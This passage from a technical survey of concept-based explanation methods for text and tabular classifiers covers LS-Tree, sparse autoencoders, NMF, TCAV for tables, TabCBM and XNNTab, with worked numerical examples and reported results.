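The mismatch shows that the model does not just add up the scores of the words in the phrase. To measure this interaction, Chen and Jordan solve the problem again without the phrase. The scores are then −0.5 and 2, the values of the single words. Including the phrase lowers both scores by 1, so the signed interaction score is −2. It would be 0 for a model that only adds up word scores.

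#### Phrases inside phrases

In a longer sentence, every phrase that contains "not funny" reflects the same interaction. If we removed only the smallest such phrase, the larger ones would still shift the word scores in the same direction. Chen and Jordan therefore first remove all the larger phrases that contain a node, then compare the scores with and without the node itself.

SelfExplain has no such correction. It scores each phrase separately, and the top two phrases in one of its illustrations are "the good soup" and "good", which are largely the same evidence. In the example about the jokes, the word "film" belongs to four of the seven phrases, so anyone who adds up relevance scores or clusters all the phrases of a dataset will count it four times. Keeping only the highest-scoring phrase in each overlapping group avoids this, but hides whether the model responds to the word or to the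 phrase around it.

#### What LS-Tree found in four classifiers

Chen and Jordan compared a linear word-counting model with three neural networks, including BERT, on three collections of reviews. For "Funny but perilously slight", BERT's strongest interaction was at the node that joins "funny" to "but perilously slight". On the Stanford film reviews, nodes where "but" joins two parts had 2.1 times BERT's average interaction score. BERT had therefore learned something about contrast that a list of important words would not show.

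The results for "not" are less reassuring, because the word alone had 4.4 times the average score and the phrase around it had only 1.7 times. The model thus treats "not" as negative in itself, possibly because the word is more common in negative reviews. In three Yelp reviews containing "while", the ratio for BERT was 2.17 where the word meant "whereas" and below 0.1 where it referred to time, but this is only an illustration.

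LS-Tree has two limitations as a concept method. It explains one text at a time and does not link a phrase to similar phrases elsewhere, so it produces importance scores but no recurring concepts. It also feeds the model texts full of blanks, which are unlike its normal inputs. Grey filler in images causes the same problem.

### Rewriting the text instead of blanking words

*Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) avoids leaving blanks in the text by having a language model rewrite it. Its post-hoc framework, UnCLE, starts from a list of concepts in the input. For text, a language model proposes the concepts, so they are topics rather than parsed phrases, but the framework also accepts concepts from other sources. The language model then writes versions of the text that include some concepts and omit others. UnCLE runs the unchanged classifier on these versions and passes the results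 to an existing method such as LIME, which fits a weight to each concept.

For example, suppose a review praises a film's humour and its acting, and the classifier's probability of "positive" is 0.9. The probability falls to 0.3 in a version without the humour, to 0.8 without the acting and to 0.2 without either. A linear fit gives humour a weight of 0.6 and acting a weight of 0.1. UnCLE can also return a rule, such as a set of concepts that is enough to keep the prediction, or a change that would reverse the prediction. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works for models whose activations a company doesn't share.

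The weights depend on how well the sentences are rewritten. On four text datasets, 94.7% to 98.1% of the rewritten sentences met the request. This check covered whether the named concepts were present or absent, but not whether everything else stayed the same. If the version without humour also sounds less enthusiastic, the weight for humour will include the effect of the lost enthusiasm. For two of the datasets, the language model that did the check had also extracted the concepts.

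Liu and colleagues then measured how often an explanation correctly predicted whether the classifier's output would stay the same when a text was changed. For BERT on film reviews, UnCLE's explanations predicted this correctly 92.6% of the time, compared with 82.4% and 73.4% for two other concept methods. The test probably favours UnCLE, because the texts were changed by concept-level rewriting, the kind of change UnCLE learns from. The user study involved only images, so it does not show whether people understand the explanations of texts.

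### Turning the parse tree into a graph

*From Text to Graph* (Yáñez-Romero, Montoyo and colleagues, 2025) turns each parse tree into a graph whose nodes are words and phrase types, such as "noun phrase". It takes the nodes' vectors from BERT and trains a graph neural network, which passes information between connected nodes, to copy BERT's classifications. A graph explanation method then searches for the small connected part of the graph that best preserves the network's prediction.

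The copy takes much less computation to run many times, but the explanation describes the copy rather than BERT. On news topics, the two models had similar F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall), with 0.94 for BERT and 0.93 for the copy. On SST-2, the scores were 0.92 and 0.85. If we read these as accuracies, the two models disagree on at least 7% of the sentences and perhaps as many as 23%. Yáñez-Romero and colleagues acknowledge that errors carry over from each step to the next, so a wrong parse can affect the copy and then the explanation.

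### Word spans that a model learns to select

Parsing produces phrases but does not group them. For a review that praises a soup, SelfExplain returned "great food" and "excellent taste" from its store as two separate concepts, although a reader would say they express the same idea. An analyst could cluster the phrase vectors, as ACE clusters segments. But each word's vector also reflects its context, so the clusters may group phrases from similar reviews instead of phrases with similar meanings.

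Two self-explaining models solve the grouping problem by learning which words to select. *EDUCE* (Bouchacourt and Denoyer, 2019) fixes the number of concepts in advance, for instance at ten. For each concept, it selects one span of 3 to 10 consecutive words and decides whether the concept is present. It then predicts the class from these yes-or-no answers alone. EDUCE also trains a second classifier to identify which concept each span belongs to, which makes the spans for one concept similar to each other and different from the rest.

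As a result, EDUCE can group different wordings. On news articles, one concept included "cash settlement of up to #36 50 million" and "the dollar dipped to a four-week low against the euro". To measure consistency, Bouchacourt and Denoyer trained a new classifier to identify the concept from the span. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 31% when they trained EDUCE without the second classifier. EDUCE itself was less accurate than a network that used the full text, though, at 87.5% against 92.1%. The spans also don't follow grammatical boundaries, so some break off awkwardly, such as "oil prices and".

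Antognini and Faltings (2021), in *Rationalization through Concepts*, object that EDUCE performs poorly and that it is unclear whether people can interpret its concepts. Their model, ConRAT, selects spans of a fixed length $\ell$, drops the concepts it considers absent, and adds up the remaining concepts' contributions to the prediction. It also penalises overlap directly. Let $M$ be a table with a row for each concept and a 1 for each selected word. The penalty is

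$$\|M M^{\top} - \ell I\|_F^2 ,$$

where $I$ is a table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. If two spans of three words share one word, the penalty is 2, and if they share none, it is 0. ConRAT therefore discourages the overlap that a parse tree creates by design.

Antognini and Faltings trained ConRAT on beer reviews with only the overall rating as a label. They kept five of its ten concepts, matched them by hand to aspects such as aroma and taste, and compared the selected words with human annotations. With spans of 20 words, the average F1 score was 44.9%, compared with 34.8% for the best competing method, which was trained on the rating for each aspect separately. In a test with five concepts and spans of 10 words, removing the overlap penalty raised the model's accuracy from 89.6% to 91.1% but made its concepts worse, lowering the F1 score from 26.9% to 18.4%.

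*Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a related self-explaining model that groups single keywords rather than spans. It is meant to put "player" and "coach" in one concept and "nba" and "nhl" in another. This handles related words but loses phrases like "not funny".

All these concepts belong to the models trained with them, so anyone explaining an already trained classifier would still have to parse the text and group the phrases.

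### Meanings that no single phrase carries

One review in the SelfExplain examples reads "the iditarod lasts for days - this just felt like it did". The Iditarod is a long sled-dog race, and the reviewer means the film was tedious. SelfExplain correctly predicted a negative review and gave "for days" as the most relevant phrase. But "for days" isn't a criticism, and neither half of the sentence is negative on its own. The smallest phrase that contains the criticism is the whole sentence, which isn't useful as a concept because it will not recur in other reviews.

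LS-Tree could show that the two halves interact, but it would not name the concept or connect it to a review that says only "too long". It also misses interactions between sentences, since Chen and Jordan parse each sentence separately. The language model in UnCLE could propose "pacing" as a concept even though the word never appears in the text. Another option is to look for the concept in the classifier's activations, where reviews that complain about length in different words may have something in common.

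## Concepts found inside language models

A classifier's vectors for "too long" and "lasts for days" may lie close together or point in the same direction, although the phrases share no words. A method that works on these vectors can therefore group both phrases into one concept, but the analyst then has to work out what the concept means.

### Clustering the vectors of words

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered the vectors that BERT computes for words in news articles. Because these vectors depend on context, two occurrences of the same word can end up in different clusters.

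They drew 250,000 sentences at random. They then dropped grammatical words such as "of" and words that appeared only once or more than ten times, which left about 210,000 word occurrences. They couldn't use many more, because the algorithm needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors.

The algorithm starts with every vector in a cluster of its own and keeps merging two clusters, always choosing the merger that increases the spread within clusters the least. For clusters with $n_a$ and $n_b$ members and centres $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, the increase is

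$$\frac{n_a n_b}{n_a + n_b}\,\|\mu_a - \mu_b\|^2 .$$

Suppose the number in "9.6%" has the vector (5, 1), the number in "2.4 percent" has (5, 2), and the number in "9.6 billion euros" has (8, 1). Merging the two percentages increases the total squared distance between the vectors and their cluster means by ½ × 1 = 0.5, while merging the two 9.6s increases it by ½ × 9 = 4.5. The algorithm therefore merges the percentages first, even though the two 9.6s are the same number. Adding the euro amount to this cluster later increases the total by ⅔ × 9.25 ≈ 6.2.

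Dalvi and colleagues found two clusters in BERT's final layer, one of percentages and one of sums of money. The next merger would have joined them into a cluster of decimal numbers. The mergers form a tree, so an analyst can choose between the broad concept and the two narrow ones.

They settled on 1,000 clusters by trial because two standard criteria gave unreliable results. Three annotators looked at 279 of the clusters, with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 (87%) meaningful. The standard was generous, since any recognisable relation counted, including a shared prefix or a capital letter. Still, 152 of the annotators' 174 labels concerned the words' meaning. Only 30% of the 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech, so testing BERT for grammatical categories alone would have missed most of them.

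One cluster combined words for mothers, aunts and grannies with words for maids, nannies and housekeepers. It also included "housekeeping" from a headline praising welfare staff for uncovering an error in disability benefits, a subject unrelated to women or homes. BERT had evidently linked the word to female roles. But this version of BERT had no classification task, so the cluster doesn't show that any prediction depends on the link.

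*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) uses the same procedure to explain classifiers. It also clusters a vector for each whole sentence together with the word vectors, so a concept can contain words, sentences or both. As in ACE, each vector belongs to only one cluster, even when it represents a sentence that complains about a film's length and praises its cast.

### Factoring a text classifier's activations

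NMF avoids this restriction because it lets an activation contain several concepts. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) applies NMF to the last layer of a trained text classifier. According to *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024), COCKATIEL then measures each concept's importance with total Sobol indices, as CRAFT does for images, and estimates how much each part of a text contributes to each concept.

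For example, suppose the concept "length" is (1, 0, 2) and the concept "cast" is (0, 1, 1). The passage "far too long" might have the activation (2, 0, 4), which is 2 × "length". The passage "lasts for days, but the cast is wonderful" might have (1, 2, 4), which is 1 × "length" plus 2 × "cast". Both passages contain the concept "length", although they have no words in common. To locate this concept in the second passage, one can delete "for days", run the classifier again and solve for the new amounts. If "length" falls from 1 to 0.2, most of the concept came from those two words.

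Jourdan and colleagues report that on reviews, COCKATIEL's concepts matched human ones better than those of competing methods. However, NMF can't handle negative activations, which many language models produce. To compare extraction methods, *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) changed two classifiers to replace negative values with zero, then trained them further, so the resulting explanations apply to the changed classifiers. A follow-up, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), instead uses semi-NMF, which can leave the classifier unchanged because it allows negative numbers in the concepts, though not in their amounts.

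### Sparse autoencoders

NMF normally looks for fewer concepts than the layer has dimensions, but a language model may represent far more concepts than dimensions. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) explains that models can do this by assigning concepts to combinations of neurons. As a result, a single neuron often responds to unrelated inputs, which makes its activity hard to interpret.

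A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the layer has numbers, and rewrites each activation using only a few of them. From an activation $a$, its encoder computes the amounts $z$, and its decoder computes the reconstruction $\hat a$:

$$z = \max(0,\ W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d z + b_d .$$

Each column of $W_d$ is a dictionary entry, which serves as a concept. The training adjusts both parts to minimise

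$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, is a weight $\lambda$ times the sum of the amounts, and it pushes most amounts to zero. The entries have a fixed length, usually 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the entries longer and the amounts smaller.

Take a layer with only two numbers and a dictionary with three entries:

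| Entry | Direction | Encoder weights | Encoder constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cast" | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| "music" | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) | 0 |
| "length" | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 1) | −2 |

For the activation (3, 4), the encoder computes 3 − 4 = −1 for "cast", −6 + 4 = −2 for "music" and 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 for "length". It replaces the negative values with zero, which leaves the amounts (0, 0, 5). The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so the reconstruction is exact. Amounts of 3 for "cast" and 4 for "music" would also give this exact reconstruction, but they sum to 7 instead of 5, so the penalty favours the explanation with a single concept.

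Two numbers can represent three concepts here only if the concepts rarely occur together. The encoder correctly returns one unit of "cast" for (1, 0) and one unit of "music" for (0, 1). But a passage with one unit of each has the activation (1, 1), and the encoder returns zero for all three concepts.

The penalty also makes the amounts slightly too small. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the best amount of "length" for the activation (3, 4) is 4.95 instead of 5, because this lowers the penalty by more than it raises the error. A common variant, TopK, doesn't use this penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest amounts.

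An SAE is a post-hoc method like NMF, but it is harder to train. Some of its entries stop responding to any input, and Poché, Jacovi and colleagues found that the usual remedy, resetting these entries during training, was very sensitive to its settings.

### Whether two autoencoders find the same concepts

An SAE starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets those weights. For an SAE with 131,000 entries trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the entries were shared across seeds. Another analyst using the same model and data might not find the other 92,000 or so entries.

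Paulo and Belrose saw the same problem in several layers of three language models. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. They conclude that the entries are a useful way to divide the activations, but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

One reason is that SAEs, like NMF, can fit the same activations equally well with different concepts. Suppose one SAE has learned the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has learned (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), which span the same plane. The first reconstructs the activation (1, 2) exactly with amounts of 1 and 2, and the second does so with amounts of 2 and 1. Both sets of amounts sum to 3, so the loss is the same for both.

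Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this effect on synthetic data in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For real language models, they estimated how likely each entry was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. Entries that reappeared carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable entries had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare features of the wording. So the concepts that matter most in an explanation are probably more reproducible than the 30% suggests. To check, an analyst can train a second SAE and keep the important entries that appear in both.

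This check is still needed when reconstruction is good. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states a similar conclusion in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

The concepts found also depend on the size of the dictionary. Suppose percentages have the activation (4, 3) and sums of money have (3, 4). A small dictionary might have only one entry for both, (0.71, 0.71), which reconstructs each as (3.5, 3.5) with a squared error of 0.5. A larger one can use (0.8, 0.6) for percentages and (0.6, 0.8) for money, with no error apart from the small effect of the penalty. The larger dictionary then has no entry for the concept "decimal number", although the language model hasn't changed. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same difference between stable and unstable entries in dictionaries of several sizes, but this doesn't mean that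 a concept in a small dictionary will reappear in a large one.

### Giving a direction a name

An analyst with thousands of directions usually asks a language model to describe what the passages that most strongly activate each direction have in common. In an example from Feldhus and Kopf, the passages mention childhood memories, an appreciation of science and the rewards of a career, and the language model describes them as "Personal experiences or opinions".

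This description is only a hypothesis, so the next step is to test it on new passages. A second language model receives the description without the activations and predicts how strongly each word will activate the direction. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual activations. In an early project that Feldhus and Kopf describe, GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, but only about 1,000 scored at least 0.8. SAE entries are meant to be easier to describe than single neurons like these. A low score can also mean that the second model made poor predictions from a good description.

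A wrong name can pass the test if the new passages are too easy. Suppose a direction responds to percentages and the proposed name is "decimal numbers", which fits every one of the top passages. We test it on two passages with percentages and two without numbers. The name correctly predicts activation in the first two and none in the others, so the correlation is 1. If we add two passages about sums of money, the name wrongly predicts activation in both, and the correlation falls to 0.5. The name "percentages" would still score 1. The test therefore needs passages that fit the proposed name but differ from the ones that suggested it.

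Even an accurate description of the top passages may not explain the prediction. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues used NMF to find concepts in a classifier that predicts professions from short biographies. One concept that counts towards "dentist" has the top words "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india". It could plausibly be named "India", but the classifier might be responding to Indian names or to the way Indian dentists' biographies are written. An analyst could test this by changing only the names and places in a biography and checking whether the concept and the prediction change.

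Another approach is to name the concepts first and then find a direction for each. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) use this approach to turn a finished classifier into a self-explaining one. A small language model lists the topics in each text, and clustering combines similar topics into concepts such as "supernatural entities". They compute each concept's direction by subtracting the mean activation of texts without the concept from the mean activation of texts with it, then measure how accurately the direction detects the concept in other texts. The method can only find concepts that the language model lists.

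### Testing explanations on a simulated reader

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues wanted to know which extraction method best helps a reader predict what a classifier will do. Testing every method on people would have cost too much, so they used language models as readers. The simulated reader receives a description of the task, the top words of each concept and the concept's importance for each class. In some versions, it also studies 20 texts with the classifier's predictions. It then predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts, this time without explanations. The classifier misclassifies about half of the 40 texts, so a reader that gives the correct labels will match it only about half the time.

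They compared five extraction methods on four datasets and five classifiers. With GPT-4o-mini as the reader, over 24,000 experiments cost about $7. NMF did best overall, ahead of SAEs and independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. The classifier's individual neurons ranked next, followed by no explanation. PCA and the closely related singular value decomposition (SVD) came last, so showing their concepts was worse than showing none. NMF also ranked first with two Gemini models as readers, while PCA and SVD placed near the bottom. The SAEs may have been at a disadvantage because they lacked the latest improvements.

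However, the explanations made no detectable difference when the reader knew the names of the classes. The explanations helped only after Poché, Jacovi and colleagues replaced names like "surgeon" with labels like "Class_0". They suspect that when GPT-4o-mini knew the names, it ignored the concepts and classified the texts itself.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues tested this with four smaller language models as readers. Some readers received only the class names, with no examples or explanations, and still matched the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets. Since the classifier had mislabeled half the texts, these readers must have given the same wrong answer on at least 40% of its errors. When given concepts, three of the four readers improved slightly and one got worse. The gains were clearest on a set of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance.

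Concept quality also had surprisingly little effect on the average score, which was 0.712 for both methods. For one group of medical professions, an SAE concept for "dentist" had the top words "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while the corresponding SVD concept was about professors and scholarship and counted against the class.

Hiding the class names creates another problem: the reader has to work out which profession "Class_0" stands for, and a concept with the top word "dentist" reveals the answer. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues tested an artificial explanation whose concepts were the original class names. It beat every real method, although it contained no information about how the classifier works. In the biography example from *ConSim*, nine of the ten professions have an NMF concept whose top words essentially name the profession. NMF may therefore have ranked first partly because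 its concepts resemble the classes.

Both studies also compared ways of presenting a concept. In *ConSim*, lists of top words worked better than short labels chosen from a set a language model had proposed. In five of the follow-up's six prompt types, the lists also worked better than descriptions written by a language model. A fluent label or description can leave out details that the word lists keep. But the readers in both studies were language models, so people might prefer the labels or descriptions.

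### Using a language model's judgement during training

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECO-Concept, a self-explaining model that makes comprehensibility part of its training. It learns 20 concept vectors together with the classifier. The concepts compete for each word, so each word belongs mainly to a few concepts. The model adds up each concept's attention over the text and computes the class scores as weighted sums of these totals.

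After a first round of training, GPT-4o writes a short summary of each concept based on the ten passages with the most attention for it. GPT-4o-mini then marks the words in other passages that the summary applies to. The training penalises the squared difference between these marks and the model's attention, with a larger weight for more important concepts.

Suppose a concept's attention to the words of "the plot drags on forever" is 0, 0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. If the summary is "complaints about pace", GPT-4o-mini might mark the last three words, and the penalty is 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.21. If the summary is "story elements", it might mark only "plot", for a penalty of 2.81. When GPT-4o finds no common meaning, the target is zero for every word, which teaches the model to use the concept less.

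Sun and colleagues compared ECO-Concept with three other methods: COCKATIEL, Yeh and colleagues' completeness method, and ProtoTEx, a self-explaining model that compares texts with learned prototypes. In the first test, which used seven datasets, participants saw four passages and tried to find the one that did not belong to the concept. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the second test, they predicted each model's output for beer reviews and news articles.

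| Method | Odd passage found, average | Output predicted, beer | Output predicted, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| Yeh and colleagues | 58.8% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 57.1% | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| COCKATIEL | 72.9% | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 80.7% | 98.3% | 86.7% |

The first test is good evidence that people found ECO-Concept's concepts more coherent. It also doesn't depend on the language models that guided training, unlike some of the automatic measures Sun and colleagues report. COCKATIEL came second, so post-hoc extraction can also produce groups that people recognise.

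The second test is weaker. Participants saw the explanation of the same text whose output they had to predict, including how much each concept contributed to each class, so they could largely read the answer from it. *ConSim* withholds explanations at this stage for that reason. The lead over COCKATIEL, 98.3% against 96.7%, is also a difference of only one answer, since each dataset had 20 texts with three answers each.

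Despite its extra constraint, ECO-Concept was at least as accurate as an ordinary RoBERTa classifier on all seven datasets. The concepts seem to have become clearer because of the language models' feedback, since training the model for equally long without it sometimes made them worse. Even with the feedback, 15% to 40% of the concepts had no clear meaning, depending on the dataset.

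## Attributes and groups of attributes in tables

Concepts extracted from images and text need names, but the columns of a table already have them. A yes-or-no column such as "married" is itself a concept, because people recognise the property and each row either has it or lacks it. "Age" is a quantity, so it needs a condition such as "younger than 25" to become a property that a row can have. Some columns, such as "char_freq_21" in a common spam dataset, mean little to most readers.

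A property can also depend on several columns at once. Suppose two loan applicants each owe 12,000, but one earns 30,000 a year and the other earns 120,000. Their debt-to-income ratios are 0.4 and 0.1, a difference that matters to a lender, but the debt column has the same value for both. The income column distinguishes these two applicants, but not the first applicant from someone who earns 30,000 and owes nothing.

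### Ranges of values as concepts

*Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) examines the concepts that LIME and similar post-hoc methods use for tables. These methods cut each numerical column into ranges. If the cuts are at 5 and 7 and the row we want to explain has the value 6.5, the concept is "from 5 to 7". Every row in that range gets a 1 and every other row gets a 0. For a column of categories, the concept is having the same category as the explained row. The method then creates many artificial rows, runs the model on them and fits a weight to each concept.

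The choice of cuts can reverse an explanation. Suppose a model approves loans with a probability of 0.1 for incomes below 20,000, 0.5 for incomes from 20,000 to 40,000, and 0.9 above that. An applicant earns 30,000, and a third of the artificial rows fall in each range. With a single concept, the fitted weight is the average prediction when the concept is present minus the average when it is absent.

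| Concept, true of the applicant in each case | Average when present | Average when absent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least 20,000 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Income from 20,000 to 40,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Income up to 40,000 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 |

Depending on the cuts, the same income appears to help the applicant, make no difference or count against approval. The weight of 0 is especially misleading, since this model uses only income. The weight is 0 because the low and high incomes both count as "absent" and their effects cancel.

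The weight also depends on the mix of artificial rows. If high incomes are three times as common as low ones, the average when the middle concept is absent rises to 0.7 and the weight becomes −0.2. Sokol and Flach derive the same effect for linear explanations in general. They also point out that switching a concept off means picking another range at random and then a random value within it, so explanations of the same row can vary between runs.

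A common default is to cut each column at its quartiles, which ignores the model. Sokol and Flach recommend training a decision tree on the model's predictions, so that the cuts fall where the predictions change. On a set of house prices, a tree with 80 groups produced more uniform outcomes within groups than quartiles did with 441. On a diabetes dataset, the tree needed 224 groups to beat the 428 produced by quartiles. However, they used the true outcomes instead of a model's predictions and scored the groups on the same rows used to form them. The comparison therefore shows that trees divide data efficiently, but doesn't test how faithfully they describe a model.

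A tree can also combine columns. It might split applicants by income and then apply a different debt limit in each income range, which approximates the debt ratio in steps.

### Rows that share a value

*Concept-Based Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pendyala and Choi, 2022) adapts TCAV, a post-hoc method, to tables. The analyst writes a concept as a condition on the columns, such as "age < 25". A computer can then sort the rows into examples and counter-examples by checking the condition on each one, so no annotator is needed. The remaining steps follow TCAV. A condition that combines columns, such as "debt / income > 0.3", would be just as easy to check, but somebody still has to think of it.

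Their score also differs from the original TCAV score because it averages the derivatives instead of taking the fraction that are positive. For the two zebra photographs with derivatives of 0.28 and −0.18, the original score is 0.5 and the average is 0.05. The average reflects the size of each effect, and a negative value means the concept counts against the class.

#### Tests on synthetic and census data

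Pendyala and Choi used TabNet, a neural network that selects which columns to use at each of several steps. They first trained it on a million synthetic rows, where a row belonged to class 1 if columns $X_1$ and $X_2$ had different signs and to class 0 if they had the same sign. Concepts such as "$X_1 > 0$ and $X_2 < 0$" received positive scores for class 1 and negative scores for class 0, as they should. For concepts based on two irrelevant columns, the linear classifiers did no better than guessing, and a statistical test removed those concepts.

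This is an XOR problem, like the one in which TCAV missed each concept on its own. TCAV works here because Pendyala and Choi supplied the right combinations. An analyst who doesn't know them faces a long search, since a table with 64 columns has 2,016 pairs of columns, each with four combinations of signs, for a total of 8,064 conditions.

The second test used Adult, a census dataset in which the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. In the training data, the share of low earners was highest among people under 25, followed by people born in Mexico, women, people born in India and people with doctorates. The TCAV scores followed the same order, so they reflect patterns in the data. But the order alone doesn't show that the network responds to age itself. People under 25 differ from others in education, marital status and working hours, and the group's CAV can include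 any of these differences.

Pendyala and Choi also compared sources of example rows. Real rows and rows from CTGAN, a network that generates realistic artificial data, gave the same trend. When they filled each column independently with random values, the CAVs for Adult became unreliable. The same procedure worked on the synthetic data, whose columns are independent. Random filling probably fails on real tables because it creates combinations that rarely occur, such as a teenager with a doctorate.

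#### A test for unfair treatment

Pendyala and Choi propose calling a model fair if its predictions are equally sensitive to the concepts "female" and "male". They compared this criterion with demographic parity, which requires the model to predict a high income equally often for both groups:

$$\varepsilon = P(\hat y = \text{high} \mid \text{female}) - P(\hat y = \text{high} \mid \text{male}).$$

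If the model predicts a high income for 10% of women and 30% of men, $\varepsilon$ is −0.2. The researchers altered the training data to produce several TabNets with different values of $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ was far below zero, the TCAV score was strongly negative for "female" and strongly positive for "male". The gap between the scores narrowed as $\varepsilon$ approached zero. Unlike demographic parity, TCAV scores can also be calculated for each layer, which shows where the bias appears.

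The evidence comes from one attribute in one dataset, and the criterion can miss a model's sensitivity to a concept. With only two groups, the examples for "female" are the counter-examples for "male", so the two CAVs should point in opposite directions. The average scores are then equal only if both are zero. But an average can also be zero because opposite effects cancel out. If moving towards "female" changes the score at a rate of 0.3 for half the rows and −0.3 for the other half, the model passes, although every prediction is sensitive to the concept.

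TCAV also needs activations and gradients. *ConceptDistil* (2022) notes that many concept methods assume a neural network, while gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, remains popular for tables. The range-based concepts need only a model's predictions, so they work for both kinds of model.

### Groups of columns learned during training

In the methods above, a person or a rule chooses the condition. *TabCBM* (Zarlenga, Shams and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a concept bottleneck model that learns which columns belong together. The model can use concept labels for some concepts or none. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes a concept in TabCBM as a nonlinear function of a group of correlated columns. A mask selects the columns, and the function turns their values into a score.

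In the loan example, the columns are debt, income and age. A mask of (1, 1, 0) keeps debt and income and removes age. If the function has learned to divide debt by income, the applicants' concept scores are 0.4 and 0.1, a difference that the debt column alone does not show.

Zarlenga and colleagues report that TabCBM matched or outperformed leading methods on synthetic and real tables. It also recovered known concepts in synthetic data, including tables modelled on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Its predictions become more accurate when an expert corrects wrong concept scores. However, TabCBM is a self-explaining model rather than a post-hoc method.

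Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, object that a mask shows which columns matter but not which values. The criticism is fair, since a mask over debt and income doesn't show the reader whether a high score means heavy or light debt. But the function behind the mask does distinguish the two, so the reader can find out by comparing rows with high and low scores.

Grouping columns by correlation can also miss useful concepts. For example, debt and income might be only weakly correlated and so end up in separate groups, even though their ratio could decide a loan application. Correlation easily groups the two education columns in the Adult dataset, which are almost interchangeable because they record education once as a category and once as a number.

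### Hidden features described through columns

Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, extract concepts from a network's hidden layer and then describe them in terms of columns. They build the model in four steps:

1. They train an ordinary neural network on the table.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations of its last hidden layer.
3. They freeze both parts and retrain the output layer to predict from the SAE's reconstructions.
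4. They multiply the output weights by the SAE's decoder, which gives each dictionary entry a direct weight for each class.

Suppose the dictionary entries are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the output weights are (1, −1). The direct weights of the entries are then 1 and 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. A row with amounts of 2 and 5 gets a score of 2 × 1 + 5 × (−0.2) = 1. Reconstructing the activation first gives (5, 4), and applying the output weights to it gives the same score, 5 − 4 = 1.

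The third step changes how the model predicts, so XNNTab is self-explaining. An analyst could still apply the SAE to a finished network without retraining the output layer, and measure how faithful its reconstructions are.

#### Accuracy

Elhadri and colleagues measured macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes equally:

| Dataset | XNNTab | Ordinary network | XGBoost | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
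|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.782 |
| Churn (bank customers) | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.750 | 0.735 | 0.601 |
| Credit | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.645 | 0.701 |
| Spambase | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.957 | 0.915 | 0.921 |
| Covertype | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.476 |
| Gesture | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.224 |
| Car | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.358 |

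XNNTab performs almost as well as an ordinary network and beats a single decision tree on all seven datasets. XGBoost, a gradient boosting program, beats XNNTab on six of them. XNNTab's improvement over the tree ranges from 0.008 on Adult to 0.186 on Gesture. In an earlier version of the work, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025), the tree was more accurate than XNNTab on Adult, at 85.1% against 85.0%.

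#### Rules as names

The dictionary entries have no names, so Elhadri and colleagues collect the training rows that activate each entry most strongly. A program then looks for a short rule that picks out as many of these rows as possible without including others. These are four of the rules for Adult:

| Rule | Strongly activating rows | Share that the rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| Not married, education level below 12, age up to 37.5 | 11,968 | 61% |
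| Not married, education level below 12, age up to 34.5 | 11,634 | 56% |
| Female, age up to 18.5, works up to 24.5 hours a week | 978 | 24% |
| Capital gain above 26,532, not recorded as "other relative" | 226 | 82% |

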